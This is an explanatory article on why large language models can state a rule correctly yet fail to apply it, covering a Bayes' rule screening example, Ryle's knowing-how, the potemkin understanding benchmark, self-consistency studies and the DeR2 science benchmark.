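# Naming the right principle versus applying it: concept identification and concept execution in large language models

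## The difference between naming a rule and carrying it out

Concept identification means naming, stating or selecting the general rule that a problem needs. Concept execution means applying that rule step by step to reach the answer. A student who recites a theorem but then guesses at the exercise has identified the concept without executing it, and large language models can fail in the same way. Most tests of these models count right and wrong answers, which does not distinguish a model that lacked the rule from one that stated it but did not follow it.

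A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on large amounts of text, adjusting billions of numerical weights to improve its predictions, then train it further on chosen examples, human preferences and problems with checkable answers. Nobody writes the rules of probability into the program as instructions. When a model states such a rule, the statement comes from the weights, or from the prompt if the user put the rule there.

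A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The researchers who popularised the method defined it as "a series of intermediate natural language reasoning steps that lead to the final output", as quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026). They left open whether a network that writes such steps is actually reasoning. At first, users got a chain of thought by asking for one. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write long chains of thought by default, which takes more computation per question. An evaluator can inspect the written steps, but this does not establish their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what produced the answer.

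### What execution involves

Here, a concept is a general rule, theorem, definition or procedure that applies to many cases. The rule for how boiling points change with pressure is a concept, while the boiling point of ethanol at sea level is a single fact. This definition concerns only behaviour, so one can measure the gap between stating and applying a rule without settling whether a model's internal representations amount to concepts or knowledge. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that internal representations partly drive what these models do, but stays neutral on that question.

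Execution has several parts. The solver has to choose a rule to follow, which may differ from the rule it named when asked. It has to fit the rule to the case by deciding what in the problem corresponds to each term and whether the rule's conditions hold. It then has to carry out the steps and combine their results into one answer. A solver that can do each part alone but fails the whole problem shows a composition failure.

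Exam questions vary in how much rule application they require. *KLEAR* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) sorts 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks into four levels on this basis. At the lowest level, the recalled fact is the answer. At the second, the question explains how the fact bears on the case. At the third, the solver must judge whether the case meets a rule's condition, and at the top level, the solver must decide which of two or more competing rules governs. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned the labels, and on a sample of 60 questions it agreed with two human annotators slightly better than they agreed with each other. It placed 61.1% of the questions at the lowest level and 16.4% at the top, so a model can evidently do well on exams like these while applying rules rather little.

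### A worked example

The following problem is an illustration, and none of the wrong answers in it come from a model. The figures come from *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011), a note to doctors on explaining risk. In a region that screens for breast cancer, 1% of women have the disease (the prevalence). A woman with cancer has a 90% chance of testing positive (the sensitivity), and a woman without it has a 9% chance (the false-positive rate). If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

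The concept that the problem needs is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a result given a cause into the probability of the cause given the result:

P(cancer | positive) = P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) / [P(positive | cancer) × P(cancer) + P(positive | no cancer) × P(no cancer)]

The vertical bar means "given". The numerator is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, the share of all women who have cancer and test positive. The other term in the denominator is 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891, the share who are healthy and test positive. The answer is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9.2%. Gigerenzer's own method uses head counts. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer, and nine of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy women also test positive, so nine of the 98 women who test positive have cancer.

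The shortcut answer of 90% comes from mistaking the chance of a positive test given cancer for the chance of cancer given a positive test. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists, 60% chose an answer between 80% and 90%, and 19% chose 1%. In an earlier study of German doctors by Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, the most common estimate was also 90%. The shortcut is a generic heuristic, meaning a familiar step that works in many similar-looking problems but doesn't follow from the rule. Its answer is far too high here because the disease is rare, but it would be nearly right if half of the women had cancer, when Bayes' rule would give 90.9%.

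A solver can miss the 9.2% in quite different ways.

| Failure | What the solver does | Working | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Names and uses the rule for the probability that two things are both true | 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.9% |
| Right rule, wrongly fitted | States Bayes' rule, then enters 91%, the share of healthy women who test negative, in place of the false-positive rate | 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.99 × 0.91) | about 1.0% |
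| Execution slip | States and fits the rule correctly, then misplaces a decimal point in 0.99 × 0.09 | 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.891) | 1.0% |
| Heuristic substitution | States Bayes' rule correctly, then reports the sensitivity | none | 90% |

Rounded to the nearest whole percent, everything in the table except the heuristic substitution comes to 1%, which is also the answer someone gets by repeating the prevalence. The final answer is therefore poor evidence of what went wrong, and it can also hide an error completely. A solver who applies the 9% to all women, instead of only the healthy ones, gets 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.09), or 9.1%, which a grader who rounds would mark correct.

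The failures also call for different remedies. A solver that states the wrong rule has failed at identification, but its answer still follows from that rule. A calculator would fix an execution slip, but it wouldn't help with a misfitted rule, where the solver enters the wrong quantity and does the arithmetic correctly. In heuristic substitution, the stated rule has no effect on the answer, which would still be 90% if the formula were deleted.

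Work on student errors often uses a coarser division. *PS²* (2026), on simulating students with language models, separates conceptual errors from procedural ones. A conceptual error is a systematic misunderstanding that makes the result wrong even when the computation is correct. In a procedural error, the student may understand the concept but applies it incorrectly. The misfitted rule and the misplaced decimal point could both count as procedural here, but it seems worth keeping them separate for language models.

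### Missing facts and facts out of reach

Hallucination usually means a model's false statement of fact, such as an invented court case or a wrong date. The solver who answers 90% in the screening problem need not have invented anything. The problem supplies every number and the formula is correct, but the solver uses them incorrectly.

Failed retrieval is harder to distinguish from failed execution, because a model may hold something in its weights and not produce it when a question calls for it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured this in 13 models using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it when primed with its original passage. They counted it as known only if the model could answer differently worded questions about it in both directions, such as where Oasis played its first gig and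 which band played its first gig at that club. Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without writing out any reasoning. With reasoning, models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

Models may well fail to recall rules they know, as they do with facts. A model that answers "90%" without mentioning Bayes' rule may not have recalled it, and a reminder might be enough. *On the Tip of the Tongue (2026)* describes a very small reminder, in which the experimenter supplies the first token of the answer and the model produces the rest. Such reminders help with recall, so they should do little for a model that has already written out the full formula.

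### Forerunners in philosophy and teaching

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Gilbert Ryle (1945) attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only because an inner act of considering a proposition guides it. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all and can recite them on demand, but may still play stupidly. Ryle wrote that the opponent might not see that a given maxim is appropriate, or might see that it is but not know how to apply it.

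One could reply that the opponent does not really know the maxims. Ryle answered with a puzzle from Lewis Carroll, in which a pupil understands the premisses and conclusion of an argument but does not see that the conclusion follows. The teacher adds that if the premisses are true, then so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts this too but still does not see that the conclusion follows, and the teacher can go on adding statements for ever with the same result. Accepting more propositions is not the same as making the inference. "Knowing a rule is knowing how", Ryle concluded, and by that standard a model that states Bayes' rule and answers 90% does not know the rule. Identification, as defined here, requires less than knowing a rule in Ryle's sense.

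Philosophers still dispute Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Paul Snowdon's later address *Knowing How and Knowing That*, which shares Ryle's title, questioned whether these are two types of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much recent work misappropriates Ryle. Whether or not there are two types of knowledge, reciting a rule and carrying it out need separate tests.

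*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) applies Ryle's terms to language models in a Hotelling market, a standard economic model in which sellers compete by choosing locations. In the baseline condition, GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy in 29.6% of judgments and carried one out in none. GPT-5-mini, another small model from 2025, described one in 37.0% and carried one out in 18.5%. The reported gap for GPT-5-mini is 29.6%, more than the difference between its two rates, presumably because some correct moves came without a correct description. Ryle allowed that a sensible person may perform well in this way without ever having come across the maxims.

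Teachers faced a similar problem. In *The Aims of Education*, which The New Republic printed in April 1929, Alfred North Whitehead complained of "inert ideas", which the mind receives but never uses, tests or combines afresh. He called preventing inertness the central problem of all education. Educational researchers later adopted the term "inert knowledge", which covers more than parroting, since a student can understand a proposition and still never use it.

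*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced a multiple-choice test that makes students choose between Newton's concepts and commonsense alternatives. Newton's third law holds that when two bodies interact, each exerts an equal and opposite force on the other. Many students prefer what Hestenes and colleagues called the dominance principle, that the bigger or more active body exerts the greater force. *Who needs Physics Education Research!?* (Hestenes, 1998) reported that in a typical university course, nearly 80% of students could state the third law at the start, but fewer than 15% fully understood it at the end. Even among 16 first-year graduate students whom Hestenes interviewed, three still applied the dominance principle to a pair of interacting vehicles, though all three could correct their mistakes once his questions drew attention to them. Researchers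 on language models have since named a similar pattern potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misuses it.

### What a diagnosis requires

To attribute a wrong answer to the gap between naming a rule and carrying it out, an evaluator has to show that the rule was available to the model, that it was the right rule for the case, and that the answer did not follow from it.

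Because recall is unreliable, a definition that a model gave in another conversation is weak evidence that it has the rule available when applying it. It is better if the rule appears in the same response or the evaluator puts it in the prompt. Putting it in the prompt is a form of oracle help, which means giving a model correct information to find out where it fails. The DeR2 benchmark uses this method for expert science problems. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a simple case in which Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, had to judge whether all the numbers in a sequence are positive. The prompt included the procedure, which was to assume that the statement is true, scan from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. This improved accuracy on short and moderate sequences, but accuracy still collapsed on longer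 ones even though the rule was in the prompt.

It often takes an expert to judge whether a rule was the right one. For example, Bayes' rule with a prevalence of 1% suits a woman who came for routine screening. If she came because she had found a lump, the 1% figure no longer applies, and a solver who departs from it may be reasoning better than one who uses it.

The evaluator needs to see the working as well as the answer, and to check it for right answers as well as wrong ones. In interviews for the *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes and colleagues found that students fairly often chose the Newtonian option for non-Newtonian reasons.

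Kim and colleagues ran a partly controlled test. They listed the knowledge behind each of their source questions and had a model write harder questions that required the same knowledge. Using the list reduced the share of candidate questions that required outside knowledge from 20.4% to 1.9%. Human annotators then checked the remaining candidates and kept 287. Eight models answered these questions unaided, then with the relevant facts supplied, and then with added statements of how those facts relate, such as which is the principle and which is the exception.

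With the facts supplied, seven of the eight models reached 83.3–100% on questions where the solver must apply a single rule to the case. Where rules compete, accuracy stayed between 62.7% and 94.3%. The further statements raised accuracy there by 2.9 to 15.3 points, so extra propositions helped these models more than they helped Ryle's pupil. The absolute scores depend on the selection of questions, because Kim and colleagues removed candidates that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, answered correctly. Differences between models are more informative. Unaided, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 92.3% on single-rule questions to 81.8% on competing-rule questions, while GPT-6.1 Sol did not drop, scoring 91.0% and 92.3%.

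## Correct definitions followed by wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "potemkin understanding" for cases where a model passes the tests people use to show they understand a concept, but does not understand it. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades that suggested a settlement where there was none. In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to write in that scheme, it produced words that did not rhyme, and when asked about those words, it answered that they did not rhyme.

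Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would define a concept correctly and then misuse it the way these models do. They conclude that exams written for people may not be valid tests of understanding in models.

### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. F_h is the set of all interpretations a person might have, and F_l is the set of all interpretations a language model might have. Each interpretation in F_h other than f* is a way a person could misunderstand the concept.

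A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*. So a person who answers every keystone question correctly must understand the concept. A model with interpretation f has potemkin understanding if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f*. Any string on which the model's f differs from f* is a potemkin.

Mancoridis and colleagues imagine a person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven. The other mistaken interpretations in this table are invented for illustration.

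| Interpretation | "Any poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables is a haiku" | 5-7-5 poem about autumn | 5-7-5 poem about trains | 5-8-5 poem about autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (f*) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person who expects eight syllables in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person who thinks that only nature poems count | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model that accepts any short three-line poem | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

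If these were the only human interpretations, the definition alone would be a keystone set, because both mistaken people reject it. The model accepts the definition but then accepts a poem with 18 syllables, and that error is a potemkin.

The argument about exams rests on the premise that people misunderstand a given concept in only a few, consistent ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions so that each common misunderstanding leads to at least one wrong answer. A person who answers them all correctly has none of those misunderstandings and so must understand the concept. This inference fails for a model because it may misunderstand the concept in ways the examiner had no reason to test for.

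Mancoridis and colleagues state the condition for validity as F_l = F_h. This is sufficient, but stronger than an exam needs. The exam could still detect a model's misunderstanding, however unlike a human's, so long as none of the model's wrong interpretations agreed with f* on the whole keystone set. They also allow that a score keeps its ordinary statistical meaning, so a model with 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on other questions from the same source. The score no longer supports the inference from exam questions to other uses of the concept.

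The argument is valid, and most of the dispute is about its premises. It assumes that people misunderstand a concept in few enough ways for a short test to rule them out, which is an empirical question whose answer will vary from concept to concept. It also assumes that a particular question, such as a request for a definition, is a keystone, and this too has to be tested empirically.

### The benchmark and its scale

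In their main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. They chose 12 literary techniques (such as haiku and slant rhyme), 9 game theory concepts (such as Nash equilibrium) and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers graded the 224 definitions themselves, accepting 94.2% of them.

The models then had to use the concepts in three kinds of task. In classification, a model decided whether an example was an instance of the concept. The researchers wrote some literary examples and took others from recent poetry competitions. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, psychologists hired through a freelancing site labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged each pairing of post and bias,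 and the majority view counted as the correct answer.

In the generation task, the model had to produce an instance of the concept that met extra constraints. A literary prompt could ask for an example that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity". In the editing task, the model had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. It might fill a gap in a haiku or alter the payoffs of a game.

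The potemkin rate is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong, counting only concepts it defined correctly. Guessing gets half the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers on that task to make a rate of 1 correspond to guessing. The overall classification rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27.5% of the questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues did not rescale the rates for generation and editing, so 0.40 on those tasks means 40% wrong.

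| Model | Classification rate as published | Wrong in classification | Wrong in generation | Wrong in editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.57 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
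| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 0.66 | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 0.55 | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the rescaling makes the numbers look bigger, and offers a corrected table. But the table halves all three columns, and so understates the failures in generation and editing by half. The conference version of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* misprints the overall classification rate as 0.44, although the seven rates above it average 0.55.

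The averages hide large differences between domains. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven, got 9% of the classifications wrong in game theory, where the answer can be calculated, but 41% wrong in psychological biases, where the answer is a majority opinion about a stranger's post. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when generating or editing examples of biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task. Each model generated only one example per concept, so the generation rates for single domains rest on about a dozen answers or fewer. The editing average mostly reflects game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

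### What the failure rates leave open

The potemkin rate, which appears to measure how often understanding breaks down after a correct definition, is close to an ordinary error rate. Requiring a correct definition excludes very little, because only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong. If the questions were spread evenly over models and concepts, a conditional error rate of 27.5% would mean an overall error rate between 25.9% and 31.7%, depending on how the models did on the concepts they defined wrongly. Harder questions would raise the potemkin rate even if the models and their definitions stayed the same.

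This kind of error rate also does not distinguish between types of failure. In another published example, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. When asked for a possible third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave an impossible length, since the third side must be between 5 and 9. This could be an execution slip, a misfitted rule or heuristic substitution, and the benchmark scores them all the same way. A model that fails to complete a haiku may have miscounted syllables. A model asked to construct a game with exactly three Pareto optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers could presumably understand Pareto optimality but fail to meet the added constraints.

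The larger gap in the evidence is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how people do on the same tasks. They considered whether the tasks might also be too hard for people, and responded with selected errors that, in their judgment, someone who understood the concept would not make. In one, a model offered "glow" and "leather" as a slant rhyme. Their argument is persuasive for that example, but much less so for the Reddit posts. It would help to know how often one of the three psychologists disagreed with the majority.

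Without such a baseline, the claim that no human would answer this way remains a conjecture, but later writers have repeated it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents it as an established observation, again using the ABAB rhyme scheme as the example.

For some concepts the conjecture is clearly false. The LessWrong post points out that students memorise definitions to pass exams and cannot always produce an example. Hestenes found that most of his physics students could state Newton's third law before the course, but few fully understood it even afterwards. The formal framework still holds, because a definition that people can recite without understanding does not count as a keystone. But many of the recorded failures may then not be potemkins in the strict sense. The post's author still guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, and takes the results as some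 evidence that models generalise badly, which seems reasonable.

Definitions may be an unreliable keystone for models too. A correct interpretation of a concept has to reject bad definitions as well as accept good ones, but the benchmark tested only whether models could write a good one. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) altered definitions of technical terms to test whether models would reject them. It reports 69 altered definitions that every model accepted, 62 of which had part of their content removed. One defined "conversational" as describing a system in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", but left out the original's requirement that the interaction be between the user and the system, an omission many people would also miss.

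Mancoridis and colleagues tried a stricter keystone in a simulation. They required a correct definition and k correct classifications, then checked whether the model would get ten further classifications right. They included only models that did better than chance. The share that passed rose from 0.19 with no extra questions to 0.40 with four. They describe this gain as modest, but ten out of ten is a demanding standard: a model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each question, would meet it only 35% of the time. If the 27.5% error rate had been the same for every concept, only about 4% would have passed with no extra questions. The actual share of 0.19 suggests that the models had mastered some concepts fairly well and others badly. Even a run of correct uses can mislead. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found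 that about 30% of the correct rules that models gave for abstract text puzzles were not the intended ones.

### Rules, purposes and a human comparison

In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) did compare models with people, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied judgments about whether someone has broken a rule. People attend to both the wording of a rule and its purpose, which can conflict. If a restaurant forbids dogs because noisy pets disturb the customers, a blind man with a well-trained guide dog violates only the rule's wording, and a woman with a squawking parrot violates only its purpose.

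Models may have memorised the published stories and results used in such experiments. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new stories to match the old ones after the models' training cutoffs. They gave either the old or the new set to 115 people and to 240 separate runs of each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B. Text and purpose both affected every model's judgments, on new stories as well as old.

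People rated how strongly they agreed, on a seven-point scale, that the person broke the rule. Violating the rule's text raised their ratings by 3.08 points in the old stories but only 2.78 in the new ones, a difference nobody had predicted. All four models shifted in the same direction, and it is hard to see how they could have memorised a human reaction that had not yet occurred. Nunes and colleagues had designed the two sets of stories to be equivalent and still cannot say exactly what differs between them.

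A second experiment used smaller and newer models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and varied the instructions and the direction of the scale. The models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's (median 0.91, lowest 0.775). In a later experiment, Nunes and colleagues varied how much 2026 models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering. Text and purpose mattered at every level of reasoning. More reasoning made no detectable difference for most models, although Claude Sonnet 5 gave the text somewhat less weight as its reasoning effort rose.

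The evidence on time pressure was less clear. People who must answer within four seconds give more weight to purpose, and people who must wait 15 seconds give more weight to text. Telling a model that it has four seconds does not change how much computation it does, so the instruction arguably should not affect the answers of a model that has mastered the concept. It did not affect those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. The answers of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash shifted as people's do, which looks more like imitation, and those of other models shifted in ways that matched neither pattern. The effects of time pressure were much more sensitive to the wording of the instructions than the effects of text and purpose were.

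In the potemkin framework's terms, the experiments suggest that for this concept the interpretations in F_l are close to those in F_h, including in ways the experimenters had not foreseen. The experiments do not overturn the benchmark results, because a model can respond to text and purpose in the right direction on average and still misjudge many individual cases. Where text and purpose conflict, there is also no agreed right answer to score against. The tasks differ too, since Nunes and colleagues put an everyday rule and its purpose in the prompt, whereas a model classifying an anacoluthon, a sudden break in grammatical structure, has to recall what the term means and then recognise it in a sentence.

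### Models that disagree with themselves

A wrong use might come from a stable misconception, like that of the person who expects eight syllables, or from conflicting notions of the same concept. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five instances and five non-instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they gave each example back to the model that had written it and asked whether it was an instance. If a model had a stable misconception, its answers would always match what it had been trying to write.

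They called the rate of disagreement incoherence, and again doubled it so that random guessing would score 1. The overall score was 0.22, so the models contradicted themselves on about 11% of examples. GPT-4o (0.64) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61) accounted for more than 60% of the contradictions. In game theory, Claude contradicted itself slightly more often than random guessing would have. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

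These results are a problem for the framework, which assigns each model a single interpretation f. No such function describes a model that treats the same string as valid in one query and invalid in another. Still, incoherence cannot explain all the failures. Gemini 2.0 Flash contradicted itself on fewer than 5% of its own examples but got 27% of the benchmark's classifications wrong. The gap may be partly due to models writing easy examples.

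The second automated test needs no hand-labelled answers to the questions it generates. It starts from a question in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, that the model has answered correctly. The model writes five more questions on the same concept, answers each one, and writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades the answers without being told where they came from. Each original answer it rejects and each altered answer it accepts counts as a potemkin. The overall rate was 0.62, also doubled, so about 31% of the grades were potemkins.

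Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound because the test can miss failures. It counts a failure whenever a model rejects its own answer. Each rejection reflects a real failure, because the model has either answered wrongly or rejected a correct answer. But if the model answers wrongly and then accepts its answer, it has failed at both answering and grading, and the test records nothing. The true number of failures must therefore be at least as high as the number recorded.

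That reasoning establishes a lower bound on failures of some kind, but not on missing concepts, because a model can wrongly reject its own answer for other reasons. In the published example, Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new one, "My dad's grandpa and your mom's grandpa were brothers." It answered that the two speakers are third cousins, which is right, since they share great-great-grandparents. But when it graded that answer, it rejected it. Claude evidently had some command of the concept, since it solved both problems, and may have made a mistake when working through the family tree a third time.

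Other disagreements may have nothing to do with the concept. The model had instructions to accept an answer only if its reasoning was completely correct, so a strict grader might reject a right answer because its explanation was loose. A model might also try to insert an error but produce an answer that is still correct. If it then accepts that answer, the test counts a correct judgment as a failure.

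A fixed grading habit could also explain the errors. A model that accepted every answer would grade all the original answers correctly and all the altered ones incorrectly, for a rate of 1, whatever it knew about cousins. Llama-3.3, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 2.0 Flash had rates between 0.82 and 0.86, not far from 1. The altered answers prevent a lenient grader from scoring well, but a high rate could still come from either leniency or ignorance.

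The two tests also rank the models differently. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest lower-bound rate but one of the lowest incoherence scores, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest lower-bound rate but one of the highest incoherence scores. If both tests measured the same defect in a model's concepts, their rankings would probably be more alike.

### Agreement and error in newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of the 32-concept benchmark on models from 2026. The nearest study is *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), a successor to the self-consistency tests. It examined ten models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, using questions from five benchmarks covering general reasoning, medicine, finance and professional work. Each model named the concept behind a question, produced something that depended on that concept,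 and then judged what it had produced. This yielded 3,951 trials on 491 concepts.

The trials used 12 tests. Two edit a multiple-choice question, for instance so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and check whether the model then chooses that option. Four concern explanations: the model writes, for example, a right answer with a wrong reason, and must later recognise it as such. The other six concern examples and properties. In one trial, Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line in a football stadium and listed its attributes, including being clearly marked and strategically important. It then answered that the example did not have all of these attributes.

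Some tests are easier to pass by luck than others, so Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the scores for chance. If C is the rate of agreement and p is the rate expected from guessing, the adjusted score is (C − p) / (1 − p), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no test, the adjusted score equals one minus the 2025 incoherence score.

Models recognised their own valid examples with an average score of 0.89 and their own invalid examples with 0.67. These scores average 0.78, which corresponds to an incoherence of 0.22, the same as the overall figure from 2025. The match is partly luck, because the concepts and most of the models had changed. Models did worst when they had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and later judge whether the reasoning was incomplete, averaging −0.08, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4o's results show how much the choice of test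 matters. It was the least coherent model in 2025 but came close to perfect agreement on several of the 2026 tests of examples and properties.

Some of the disagreement is also hard to interpret. A model may try to change a question so that "none of the above" is correct, but leave one of the original options correct by mistake. If it then chooses that option, it answers the new question correctly but is counted as inconsistent. Random variation between runs seems to matter less. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 trials five times each, an average of 92.3% of a trial's outcomes matched its most common outcome.

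They then asked whether consistent models are more reliable, using medical cases in which clinicians had confirmed that a language model made a mistake. For each model and medical concept, they compared the model's self-consistency with how often it repeated the known mistakes. They controlled for the model's accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions on which average accuracy was 90%.

More consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. In a logistic regression over 440 model-concept pairs, the coefficient on self-consistency was 1.116, so moving from chance to perfect consistency would roughly triple the odds of repeating a mistake. The result is statistically significant after accounting for correlation between observations from the same model (p = 0.036). Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma. Developers want a model to review its work by the same standards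 it used to produce it, but such a model may also approve its own errors.

The association holds only between models. When the regression compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 and was indistinguishable from zero, so a model's consistency on a concept did not predict whether it would make mistakes with that concept. The finding effectively has a sample of only ten models, and any trait that varies between them could explain it. The association also weakened substantially without the test on incomplete reasoning. That test fairly closely resembles one of the known mistakes, in which models gave broadly correct triage advice but left out when to seek urgent care.

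Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they could not fully separate consistency from a general tendency to say yes. The consistent answer in all four tests of explanations is "yes", so a model that always agreed would score perfectly without applying any concept.

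## Expert science problems with the needed concepts supplied

Unlike tests of definitions, oracle help, which gives the model the concepts it needs, can rule out a failure to recall them. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, applied this method to recent theoretical science. Their benchmark, DeR2, presents each question under four conditions, from the question alone to the question plus every concept an expert thinks it needs.

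Most of the researchers work at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, or belong to M-A-P, a non-profit research community. They built DeR2 to study systems that search the scientific literature and answer questions from what they find. When such a system is wrong, it may have missed the right document, overlooked the relevant theorem in it, or failed to apply the theorem. Ying and colleagues report that some models fail at the last stage, "correctly naming concepts but failing to execute them as procedures". Their scores show that models lose many points even when given the concepts, but it is much less certain that those models had first named the concepts.

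### How the annotators built an item

The 81 annotators were PhD students at elite Chinese universities, who earned 2,500 yuan per question and worked only in their own fields. Each item started from a theoretical paper published between 2023 and 2025. Annotators excluded papers whose conclusions depend on experiments, surveys or simulations, since nobody can derive such results from concepts alone.

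The annotator wrote a question based on the paper with a single answer, usually a number, a formula or a short conclusion. Longer answers needed a checklist for grading. The annotator then listed exactly the concepts the solution requires and wrote a reference rationale, an expert's step-by-step solution that had to use every listed concept and no outside knowledge. Annotators could use AI tools to brainstorm or summarise, but had to decide on the final question and answer themselves. Without human direction, the tools tended to produce questions that had a minor intermediate quantity as the answer or had several defensible answers.

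The documents came from the source paper's reference list. The annotator found at least one paper containing each concept, then added distractors, papers on the same topic that contain none of the concepts. The average item has 6.5 documents, and none may reveal the answer. A reviewer who had at least three accepted items then checked everything.

The annotators also had to show that each item was hard enough but not impossible by testing it on a model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025, or ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. The model had to fail all three attempts when given only the question. It then had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts when given the concepts as well.

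If the model succeeded all three times with the concepts, the annotator could edit the question or the concept list, including by removing a concept, until the model failed. The annotator could also replace the concepts with the documents and keep the item if the model then failed at least twice, though Ying and colleagues discouraged this for large document sets.

This procedure favours items that the calibration model solves about half the time. Suppose that with the concepts supplied, it solves an item with probability p on each attempt, independently. The chance that three attempts include both a success and a failure is

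1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p)

An item that the model solves half the time has a 75% chance of passing, compared with 14% for an item it solves either 95% or 5% of the time. Reviewers reran the test, and if they used the same model, the chances of passing both times are 56% and 2%, respectively. The benchmark therefore leaves out most problems on which the calibration model executes the concepts reliably and most on which it hardly ever does, so the selection builds in some failures even when the concepts are supplied.

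### A worked item about permutations

One published item concerns Schubert coefficients, whole numbers that count the solutions to certain geometric intersection problems. One can test whether such a coefficient is zero by writing down a system of polynomial equations and checking whether it has a solution. The task is to count the equations that one method, the lifted formulation, produces for three rearrangements of the numbers 1 to 4: u = 2143, v = 3124 and w = 4132. The item evidently comes from a worked example in Pak and Robichaux's *Vanishing of Schubert Coefficients* (2024), which uses the same three rearrangements.

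Each solution to the geometric problem is a flag, meaning a line inside a plane inside a three-dimensional space, and so on. Three permutations, u, v and w₀w, each impose a condition on the flag. To get w₀w, replace every number x in w with 5 − x, so that 4132 becomes 1423. The method builds the condition for w₀w into the flag's coordinates, so only u and v produce equations.

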